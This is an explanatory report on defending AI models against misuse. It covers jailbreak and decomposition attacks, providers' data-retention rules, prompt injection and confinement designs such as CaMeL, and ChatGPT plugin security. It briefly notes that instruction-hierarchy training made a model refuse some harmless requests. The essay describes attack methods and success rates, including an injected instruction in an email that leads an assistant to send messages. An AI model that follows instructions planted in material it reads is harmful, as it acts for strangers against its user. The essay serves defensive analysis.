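In best-of-N jailbreaking, which Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives as an example, someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt and hopes that one works. If each version independently has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, 300 versions give the attacker a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ chance of success, or about 95%. A filter that judges each prompt separately can therefore block 99 out of 100 and still fail to stop the attack. With a record of recent prompts, the provider could spot the near-copies early and suspend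 the account.

Splitting a task into parts is harder to detect because the parts don't have to resemble each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (June 2025), Brown and colleagues built a benchmark for this kind of attack from tasks that leading models refuse to do and weaker open-weight models cannot do. They found that an attacker could make progress on these tasks by asking a strong model small, innocent-looking questions in separate conversations. Because no single question revealed the attack, they recommended defences that keep some memory across conversations.

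A calculation with invented figures shows what memory adds. Suppose that 1 account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker. Suppose also that a certain kind of request, such as a question about weaknesses in login systems, is 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker's account as from an ordinary one. Under Bayes' rule, each request of this kind multiplies the odds that the account is malicious by 1.5. After n of them:

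odds = (1 / 9,999) × 1.5ⁿ

| Related requests on record | Probability that the account is malicious |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 30 | 95% |

A provider that keeps no data has only the evidence in the first row. If it suspended accounts on that evidence, it would suspend more than 6,600 innocent customers for every attacker. With 30 requests on record, it would suspend about one innocent customer for every 19 attackers.

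These figures treat each request as independent evidence, which overstates how well the detector would perform. A hospital's security team might ask 30 questions about login systems because it is testing its own. If those 30 requests carry only as much information as five independent ones, the probability stays below 0.1%. An attacker can also divide the requests among three accounts, which leaves each account at 0.6% unless the provider links them. Keeping records makes it possible to link the accounts, but the provider may still miss the connection.

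In this example, the provider could store one number per account and update it with each request, without keeping any text. OpenAI's terms exclude a customer's content from its abuse logs but treat the output of its classifiers as a separate kind of data, so storing this number may have been compatible with zero retention all along.

A score is much less useful than the text, though. It reflects only the misuse that the classifier was designed to detect at the time of the request. If investigators learn of a new kind of attack, they can't search last week's requests for it. They also can't tell from two scores that two requests were halves of the same program, or use a score to clear an honest customer.

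### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic changed its terms for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is on general sale. Anthropic classed both as "Covered Models", its name for models that are much more capable than earlier ones and pose a higher risk if misused. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers for these models for at least 30 days, including when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

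The rule overrode existing zero-retention arrangements for the new models. A customer with such an arrangement could still use older Claude models without data retention, but a request to Fable 5 returned an error until the customer turned retention on. Customers of Anthropic's own API could turn it on for a single workspace, a separately managed part of their account, and keep zero retention in the others. The rule didn't affect users of Claude's consumer apps, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

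By default, no Anthropic staff can read the data. If the company's automated systems flag something, only a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and each time they do, it is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. On Amazon's and Google's main services for Claude, the data stays in the cloud company's environment.

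Many businesses still declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests, refused to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

In a risk report that August, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the new rule. It also recognized that its business could suffer if competitors did not adopt a similar one. OpenAI did not adopt one, and on 19 August it promised to keep offering zero retention for its most capable models and previewed another way to detect misuse. The next day Bloomberg reported that Anthropic planned to soften its rule.

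Anthropic confirmed this on 1 September, 12 weeks after the rule took effect. It announced a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor until the system was ready. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1 After Enterprise Pushback* (Willing, 2026) attributed the change to businesses that had struggled to use the models with sensitive information.

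### How good were the customers' reasons?

Customers had good reason to worry that a court could suspend a 30-day limit on keeping their data. In 2025, in a copyright suit brought by *The New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero retention, because it had never stored their data. The suit later forced the company to produce 20 million chats, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

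An intruder can steal whatever a provider stores. Encryption helps only while the keys are safe, and automatic deletion limits how much an intruder finds at any one time. Even an authorised reviewer may be a problem for a law firm, because the firm has promised its clients that outsiders won't read their documents.

Customers also couldn't predict what would lead to a review, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had disclosed its specific criteria for calling something unsafe or a cyberattack. A bank's engineers might write about software flaws every day without knowing whether Anthropic's staff would read their work. Providers have a reason for some secrecy, because precise criteria would show attackers what to avoid. An independent auditor could check the criteria without publishing them, but neither company had published an audit of its new design by early September.

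Businesses objected more to who held the records than to the records themselves. They already monitor their own employees for wrongdoing, and many told Anthropic that they wanted help monitoring agents. Monitoring also benefits them, since some of the misuse that Anthropic reported in 2026 involved credentials stolen from business customers, and the use of stolen credentials is hard to notice without a record of normal traffic.

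### How can a provider search records that it doesn't hold?

OpenAI and Anthropic arrived at similar designs. In both, the customer can store the records, and the provider's software searches them for patterns.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system that supplements the company's existing filters, which judge each interaction separately. The text stays in storage that the customer controls, where OpenAI's software examines related interactions together. If the software finds a pattern of misuse, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who appeals can choose to show OpenAI the relevant text.

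Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can keep traffic records in the customer's own cloud account. Software checks a moving window of recent traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. Customers can choose separately whether to store the records themselves, whether to hold the encryption keys, and whether to have review fully automated. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but cloud companies bill customers for storing and moving the data.

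| | 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | With Anthropic or the cloud company | In the customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses | In the customer's storage, or encrypted on OpenAI's servers |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company; eligible customers can manage their own | The customer, if it chooses | The customer, in the design OpenAI previewed |
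| What the software reads | Prompts and answers from the past 30 days | A moving window of prompts and answers | Related prompts and answers |
| Who sees an alert | Anthropic's approved reviewers | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity |

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial-security group spent months working with Anthropic on these questions. The group includes the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and other large American banks.

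It matters who sees the alert when the person misusing the model is the customer or the employee who handles the customer's alerts. OpenAI would still learn enough to suspend the account. Anthropic says it sends flags directly to the customer and that "their people take it from there". Anthropic has kept its power to enforce its rules, but did not explain in the announcement what it would learn from a flag that the customer ignored.

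Anthropic reduces this danger by offering temporary zero retention only to eligible organisations, mainly for their own internal applications. The fake accounts used to copy Claude would be unlikely to qualify. A criminal with a stolen password could still use a bank's Claude account, but the bank would have strong reason to act on the alert.

An attacker who spreads a task across several companies' accounts may be harder to catch. Each company's records could be stored separately under different keys, and two alerts marked "cyber, severe" would not show that the same person caused both. To link them, the provider's software would have to compare records from different customers, some of whom might object.

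In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, compared OpenAI's system with Anthropic's original rule. He said Anthropic wanted enough material to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. He thought OpenAI's design was feasible but hard to verify.

A provider's privacy promises are hard to verify because software has to decrypt text to read it, wherever the text is stored. A provider can truthfully promise that its employees can't see a document even though a program they wrote is reading it. The customer then has to trust that the program reports only what the provider promised.

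Confidential computing could make such a promise easier to check. A processor runs the program in a sealed area of memory that the machine's operator can't read. In a process called remote attestation, the processor also signs a statement identifying the program, which the customer can check before releasing a key. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, presented these techniques in a talk that he summarised in *Improving Safety with Privacy*. He listed software updates and appeals among the unsolved problems. Detectors need frequent updates, and each new version is another program that the customer has to trust. Customers also have to trust the company that made the processor.

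### What have the companies delivered?

OpenAI had promised to begin introducing Private Safety Processing in September and to publish a technical white paper. Its current terms list the system as an option, with a setup guide, and refer customers to an appendix of the white paper. The terms still list ordinary zero retention as well. OpenAI also offers zero retention to approved API customers for GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's category for the most dangerous abilities.

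The same terms allow OpenAI to withdraw zero retention for particular models from particular customers, after telling them in writing. It can do so in two ways:

- **Private Retention:** OpenAI keeps customer content in encrypted logs on its own systems. Software may examine the logs, but people may not unless the law requires it.
- **Safety Retention:** OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag and let people read it. It can impose this only if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent activity that poses a severe risk.

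These powers make OpenAI's promise weaker than its August announcement suggested. OpenAI can use them on one suspicious customer without changing the terms for everyone, but the required notice warns that customer. Private Retention may also miss slow attacks, because OpenAI says that for some interfaces it keeps flagged content and only a sample of other requests. If the sample were one in ten, OpenAI would keep about three of 30 related requests that escaped the filters. With three requests instead of 30, the probability in the earlier example falls from 95% to 0.03%.

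Anthropic has moved more slowly. It planned to make Enterprise Frontier Safeguards broadly available in the fall, and its sign-up page describes a phased rollout to eligible customers. When it released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, it applied both the 30-day rule and the temporary exemption to the model. Eligible customers can therefore use Anthropic's most capable general model without Anthropic keeping any record that would let it connect their requests. The company can withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse.

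Claude Opus 5.5 is not a Covered Model, so the 30-day rule doesn't apply to it. An attacker with access to a zero-retention account could use Opus 5.5 for the parts of a task that don't need Fable.

### Did the providers keep their promise?

Until June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic largely kept their promise to store no data, which made slow misuse harder to detect. Nobody has shown how much they missed. Anthropic reported substantial evidence of attempted misuse when it announced its new system, but gave no figure for accounts with zero retention. It would not have stored much of the evidence needed to count misuse on those accounts.

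Anthropic then withdrew the promise for its most capable models, but restored it for many of the customers who cared most. It could change the terms easily because the rule applied to new models that no customer yet depended on, but keeping the change was hard because customers could refuse to buy and OpenAI still offered what they wanted. With a common rule for all providers, Anthropic would not have had to fear losing business to a competitor. Law firms would still have had a duty to their clients, though, so some customers would probably have stayed with older models or run open-weight models themselves.

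The new systems are a promising workaround because they let a customer such as a bank stop a provider from holding its records but still allow software to search them, whereas the original promise ruled out both. Providers could probably have offered a simple version in 2023, when cloud companies already sold storage encrypted with customers' own keys. They could have promised to keep no copy of the data while reserving the right to scan the customer's copy. That would have required extra engineering and some trust, and a competitor offering plain zero retention might have won the most cautious customers.

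Providers also had less reason to build it in 2023, when models could do much less for a patient attacker. Brown and colleagues did not publish their benchmark until 2025. The original decision looks more like a failure to foresee the danger than a choice to ignore it. By 2026 the danger was well known, but Anthropic still needed help from more than 100 customers to design a replacement they would accept.

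## Why do models mix instructions with the data they read?

A customer's software sends a chat request as separate messages, but the provider's software joins them into one list of tokens before the model runs. The provider's rules, the user's question and any web page the model has fetched all end up in this list. Only markers between them show where each part came from, and the markers' effect depends on training. A model can therefore follow an instruction in material it was only supposed to read. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

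### One list of tokens

Maria sings in a choir and uses an email assistant that can read her inbox and send messages. She asks it to summarise her latest email, in which the choir's leader wrote, "Rehearsal moves to Thursday. Please forward this to all the tenors."

The model receives a marker that opens the system message, followed by the assistant's rules and its list of tools. Another marker opens Maria's turn, which contains her request. The model's own call to the tool that fetched the email comes next, followed by a marker for tool results and the email itself. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) explains that these markers are special tokens that let a model tell message types apart.

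A good summary would mention the new day and the leader's request. But the model might forward the email instead, because the leader's request and Maria's are both in plain English and the model processes them in the same way. Sending the tenors the email twice would be harmless, but a model that makes this mistake could also follow a stranger's instructions and send messages from Maria's account.

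What the model should do depends on more than the email's wording. If Maria had written "Do what the choir leader asks", forwarding it would have been correct.

Providers train models to give some markers more weight than others. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), ordinary training data strengthen this effect, because the answers in recorded chats nearly always follow the system prompt. Text after a privileged marker therefore has more influence, whoever wrote it. A customer's software can make an email more dangerous by labelling it as the user's message. Wallace and colleagues note that developers of summarising tools typically put the instruction and the outside document in the same message.

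### Why databases can keep commands and data apart

Database software once had a similar weakness. A website might look up a customer by pasting the name from a web form into a command written in SQL, a language for querying databases. Someone could type a piece of SQL instead of a name, and the database would run it.

Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries. The program gives the database a command with a placeholder for the name, and supplies the name separately. The database then treats whatever someone types as a name to look up, never as part of the command.

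A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned security professionals against treating the two problems as alike. Inside a model, he wrote, "there is only ever 'next token'". SQL injection peaked around 2010, and safer defaults made it rare only after a decade of break-ins. He thinks a similar wave could follow as companies build language models into most of their software, and he doubts anyone will find as complete a remedy.

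### From chatbot to agent

Mixing instructions and data did little harm in a chatbot that exchanged text with one person and could take no other actions. The user could persuade it to abandon its role and give a forbidden answer, but a stranger could influence it only if the user pasted in the stranger's text.

Both limits disappeared in 2023, when providers began connecting models to websites and other companies' software through plugins and tool calls. Strangers' text could now reach the model without the user's help, and the model's output could send an email or change a file. David C advises designers to assume that a successful attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use.

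Researchers have shown that EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, could leak a company's data without any action by the user, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The security organisation OWASP again ranked prompt injection as the greatest risk to language-model applications in August 2026, but Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reported few incidents.

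### Training a priority order

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to teach a model which messages to follow when instructions conflict. They ranked the system message highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own output, and tool results.

They needed examples of instructions the model should follow and of ones it should ignore. For the first kind, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For the second, they trained it to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction weren't there. They also trained another model to insert distracting instructions into search results, and used these results to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the same answer it had given without the inserted instructions.

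The trained model's defence against attempts to extract its system prompt improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusal training, rose by more than 30%, although the training included no jailbreaks. However, the training also led the model to refuse or ignore some harmless requests. It taught the model to ignore every instruction in a web page or tool result, which would be wrong whenever Maria asked her assistant to do what an email said.

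Newer models resist injection much better. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a fixed set of attacks on models with no added defence. The attacks succeeded 58.6% of the time against GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5. When the benchmark's own software generated the attacks instead of using the fixed set, the rate for Haiku rose to 1.8%.

More training doesn't always help. *PromptArmor* (2025) left out the training method SecAlign because it made models worse at following instructions even when nobody was attacking them. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reported that training on more attacks had left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

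Providers also run classifiers that look for injected instructions, so an attacker has to fool both the classifier and the model. Anthropic tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser, against an attacker that adapted its methods and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded. Older safeguards reduced this to 7.6%, and improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

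### How many attempts does the attacker get?

An attacker can easily send another email, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts. As with repeated jailbreak prompts, the chance of at least one success grows with each attempt. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one attack is likely to resist similar ones. The security firm Gray Swan found that a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and to 63% with 100, about 13 times the rate for a single attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% and 99%.

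Anthropic and OpenAI publish injection rates in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. The following results from 2026 come from VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* for Opus 5, Digital Applied (2026) for Fable 5 and Cross for GPT-6 Sol:

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
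| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Writing code, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Writing code | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Injection through outside material | Not stated | 2.87% |

Resistance to attack depends as much on the kind of task as on the model. Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in a restricted coding environment, but it failed most of the time against a persistent attacker when it operated a computer through the screen.

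Opus 5's rate on Gray Swan's test was 2.0% over 15 attempts, much lower than the 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. If attempts were independent, Opus 5's rate would grow to about 13% over 100 attempts. The true figure is probably lower, since repeated attempts tend to add less than independent ones would.

Attacks on Opus 5 also failed in all 129 browser scenarios. This is a strong result, but the sample can't rule out a small risk. Even if attacks succeeded in 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of this size would have a 5% chance of finding none. The result also applies only to the attacks that the testers tried. Attacks succeeded 2.09% of the time in a coding test of Opus 4.8 but never in an earlier coding test of Opus 4.6, perhaps because the later test used stronger attacks.

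The headline result can also hide a weakness. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's test. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objected that the same system card showed Mythos 5 and its safeguards becoming less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic had played this down under a reassuring headline.

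VentureBeat compared documents from four companies and found that only Anthropic showed how the success rate of prompt injection attacks rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5, covering only known attacks in one setting, and Google published no injection success rate for its Gemini 3 models.

### Confining what outside text can influence

Designers can also accept that some injections will fool the model, and restrict what it can do afterwards. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

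The simplest design lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. A customer service bot built this way could send people a link to their last order. In another design, a separate model reads each document and can answer only yes or no to a question such as "Is this an invoice?" A malicious document can then be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't affect how the system treats the other documents.

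An agent can also settle on a plan before it reads any outside data. If Maria asks her assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, it can plan to read the calendar and then email the boss. An injected instruction in the calendar can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still alter the email's contents.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, develops this idea further. It builds on a design that Simon Willison had proposed in April 2023, with one model that plans and another that reads. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to send a reminder to the choir's pianist, whose address is in the leader's email. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

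1. A privileged model sees Maria's request but never the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds the pianist's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches tags that record where the text came from and who may read it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. The program can require the answer to have the form of an email address.
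4. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted, because it came from an untrusted email.
5. Before the interpreter sends anything, a security policy checks the tool call and the tags. If Maria already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the policy can block it or ask her to approve it.

The leader's request to forward the email has no effect, because the program contains no forwarding step and the quarantined model can't add one. An injection could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) acknowledged that his own design had this flaw. CaMeL addresses it with tags and policies.

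Much of CaMeL's protection comes from its policies. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the policies on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

### What does CaMeL cost?

AgentDojo, a common test for these defences, has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on it. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when nobody was attacking. *SecureClaw* also describes a less strict defence, which completed 59 tasks and let a few attacks through. Five models with no defence completed between 63% and 90% of the tasks in *AutoDojo*'s tests, which used three of the four task groups. The tests used different models, so they give only a rough idea of how much the defences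 reduce task completion, but the reduction is clearly large.

CaMeL has trouble with tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds, because a program written in advance can't specify what to do about an email that nobody has read yet. In one rerun without policies, the task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the privileged model wrote a program that could use whichever tool the file called for. That made the agent useful again, but it also let whoever had written the file control the agent.

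Agents that operate a computer through the screen need even longer plans, because the plans have to cover every window or notice that might appear. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues built such an agent in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). Its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five in AgentDojo, and it kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still couldn't add steps to a plan but could influence which branch the agent took, for example with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice.

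Systems of several agents need a further safeguard. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that one agent could treat text as untrusted and then include it in its instructions to a second agent, which trusted the whole message. They added a separate channel for data between agents. In their tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with the extra channel. Agents completed fewer tasks with the added protection, but the loss was modest for the strongest models, so it may keep shrinking as models improve.

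Customers also have to write the security policies and keep them up to date. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks a plan against these policies before any tool runs, then has the model repair a plan that breaks them. This prevents an agent from doing most of a long job before a policy stops it, but someone still has to decide what the policies should be.

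### Were separate channels a real alternative?

Language models take in instructions and data as a single sequence because they are trained on ordinary documents, which contain questions, facts and commands together. OpenAI's first API used this format, but OpenAI didn't choose it over a working design that kept instructions separate.

A developer could in principle label every token inside the model with its source, in a way that outside text couldn't imitate. If a user asked for a summary of an email, the labels would identify which words came from the email, but not how much those words should affect the answer. They must have some effect, or the model couldn't summarise the email. Developers would still have to train the model to use the facts in an email without following its commands, and the model might follow commands in an email unlike any of its training examples.

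Research so far supports this doubt. In April 2025 Willison wrote that nobody knew a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one kind of text while safely applying them to another. Microsoft found that marking the outside text more clearly makes injection harder, but David C classes this as a method that only reduces the risk. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point to a similar problem in image recognition, where researchers have spent more than a decade trying to stop deliberately altered inputs from fooling models and have not solved it.

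Under the causal test, using a single sequence was therefore not an avoidable error, because no workable alternative inside the model was known in 2020 or 2023. Giving a model powerful tools while it read strangers' text was more avoidable. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, before OpenAI announced plugins, and operating systems had limited what untrusted programs could do since the 1960s. David C similarly recommends that a language model reading someone's text have no more privileges than that person. Companies could have applied this rule from the start. But an assistant that followed it strictly couldn't have read a stranger's email and then replied from Maria's account, so she might well have chosen a more permissive competitor.

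Customers can still add confinement to their own software without waiting for a new kind of model, and a complete fix is unlikely to make this unnecessary. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, and OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that a full solution may never come. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described even the attack success rate of about 1% in Anthropic's browser tests as a meaningful risk. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk.

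## Could the plugin store and the open tool protocol be changed once others had built on them?

Because a model may follow a stranger's instructions, the harm it can do depends partly on which tools it can reach. In March 2023 OpenAI introduced plugins that connected ChatGPT to other companies' tools. It reviewed the plugins and listed them in its own store. In November 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for the same purpose, which any company can use without permission. OpenAI closed its store about a year after announcing plugins. Nobody can close MCP, but its maintainers replaced a basic part of its design in July 2026.

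### How a ChatGPT plugin worked

A plugin was a web service that ChatGPT could call. Its developer published a manifest, a short file with the plugin's name, its login method, a contact address and a link to a second file listing the requests the service accepted. The manifest also held two descriptions, one for people and one for the model. In the sample manifest in OpenAI's launch post, *ChatGPT plugins*, the description for people was "Manages your TODOs!" and the one for the model was "An app for managing a user's TODOs".

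In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) traced what happened next, using the travel site Kayak as an example. When a user switched on Kayak's plugin, ChatGPT added the description written for the model to the conversation. If the user then asked for a flight, the model used the description to identify the plugin as relevant, picked the flight search from the list of requests and filled in details such as the departure city. ChatGPT sent the request to Kayak's server, sometimes adding the user's country and state. The server returned a list of flights, which the model used to write an answer.

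The plugin description written for the model was part of its prompt. A dishonest developer could put instructions in it, and a user who read only the description written for users wouldn't see them.

Some plugins needed no login. Others used OAuth, a standard that lets users sign in on the service's own page and allow ChatGPT to act in their account without giving it their password. The model could then read private files through the plugin and, in some cases, change them.

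OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them. It required encrypted connections, a login for any plugin that acted on a user's behalf, and a confirmation step before any request that might change the user's data. It identified users to plugins only by a code that expired within a day. It also said it would remove plugins that changed after the review. But a plugin ran on its developer's server, where OpenAI could not see the code. A developer could start using people's data differently without changing either of the files OpenAI had reviewed.

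### What outside researchers found in the store

Before launch, OpenAI's testers found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent emails and bypass safety restrictions. In response, the company restricted what plugins could do and admitted only a small group of users at first.

To find such problems systematically, Iqbal and colleagues listed the attacks that plugins, users and ChatGPT could make on one another, assuming that none of the three could trust the others. They began with attacks known from websites, phones and smart-home devices, then worked out what other attacks each party's capabilities would allow. To test the list, they read the files of the 268 plugins in the store on 6 June 2023 and a few later ones, and tried out those that looked risky. They revised the list when a plugin revealed a new kind of attack or when an attack they had imagined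 proved impossible.

| What the plugin appeared able to do | Number of plugins |
|---|---|
| Manipulate users, for example with slanted recommendations | 37 |
| Collect users' data for its own benefit | 35 |
| Take over a user's account on another service | 27 |
| Capture all requests on a topic | 14 |
| Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| Take control of a ChatGPT session | 6 |
| Take over a user's computer | 2 |

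These figures count plugins with a risky capability, and Iqbal and colleagues did not accuse the developers of using it. Some plugins needed the access to work. For example, a plugin that turns conversations into PDF files has to receive the conversations. The privacy policy of one such plugin said it collected no personal information, but in a test it received a conversation containing login details. Another plugin, for managing remote computers, prompted users for their passwords or private keys. The store also listed two plugins twice, with identical files.

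OpenAI replied that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. Iqbal and colleagues answered that the issues put users and plugins at risk too. At least one plugin developer had already reported a problem to OpenAI because only OpenAI could fix it, but OpenAI had not done so.

*Plugin Vulnerabilities*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, later counted 445 approved plugins, of which 51 (11%) used OAuth. These deserved the closest review because they could probably act in a user's account or read personal data. The blogger tried a few and found several that a malicious web page could misuse through prompt injection.

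By then OpenAI had a rule that it would reject any plugin that took an action without asking the user to confirm it. The blogger doubted that reviewers enforced the rule, since approved plugins were breaking it. Each developer also had to build the confirmation step. Embrace The Red suggested that OpenAI build it into ChatGPT instead, so that a single change would protect the users of every plugin. The blogger had contacted OpenAI at least four times and received little response.

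In the summer of 2023, the company Salt Security reported three flaws in how plugins handled logins and permissions, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI fixed the one in ChatGPT for everyone, but the other two were in outside companies' software, and those companies had to release their own fixes. All three were patched within months.

### Closing the store

OpenAI began to replace plugins less than eight months after announcing them. In November 2023 it introduced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users can set up with their own instructions, files and connections to other services. On the same day it removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs*. Shortly before Christmas it emailed plugin developers asking them to turn their plugins into GPTs. According to a forum notice, *Plugin Store and New Chats With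 Plugins*, nobody could install a plugin or start a conversation with one from 19 March 2024, and existing conversations could continue only until 9 April.

OpenAI gave commercial reasons for closing the store. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that plugins lacked "product market fit". When OpenAI announced the closure, the store had just over 1,000 plugins, while users had already made hundreds of thousands of GPTs. Gizmodo suggested that security concerns might have been part of the reason. If so, moving from plugins to GPTs was at best a partial remedy, because Salt Security found flaws in GPTs too.

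Much of the disruption from closing the plugin store fell on plugin developers. In the forum thread *Are plugins no longer available?*, a developer who built plugins for clients complained that the store had disappeared before its replacement opened. OpenAI said that GPTs had "full feature parity" with plugins, according to Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* (2024), but some developers said on social media that plugins had been better.

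When OpenAI closed the plugin store, it withdrew one list of services, but much of the plugin design survived. Models continued to choose tools by reading descriptions of them. A custom GPT could have "actions", which kept the file of permitted requests and the plain-language descriptions. Function calling, which OpenAI added to its API in 2023, applied a similar idea to customers' own software. The customer's software runs the tools, so OpenAI doesn't need a store and doesn't review them.

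OpenAI is now closing down custom GPTs as well. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gives the standard retirement date as 11 December 2026, with extensions to 11 February 2027 for some organisations. The replacement is a new product that OpenAI again calls plugins. These plugins combine written instructions with connected apps, which developers can build on MCP servers, according to *Plugins in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT itself now handles confirmation, and since June 2026 users have been able to choose whether an app asks permission every time, before any change or only before important changes (*Plugin UI changelog*).

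This second closure also affects people who had no part in the decision. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* warns that a public GPT may disappear for users everywhere if its creator's organisation is on the retirement schedule. Pickaxe, a company that sells a replacement, says that OpenAI's migration tool carries over a GPT's instructions but not its custom actions, which developers have to rebuild. Zapier, which connects business applications, was among the first companies with a ChatGPT plugin. It later offered AI Actions, which it has also stopped supporting, and now sends customers to its MCP server.

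OpenAI could therefore undo its choice without anyone's consent, though doing so would leave others worse off. But it couldn't retrieve the conversations and login details that users had already sent to plugin developers.

### How MCP connects a model to a tool

When OpenAI launched plugins, it expected open standards to emerge for connecting applications to models, and said it was working on an early attempt at one. Twenty months later, Anthropic released the standard that became common.

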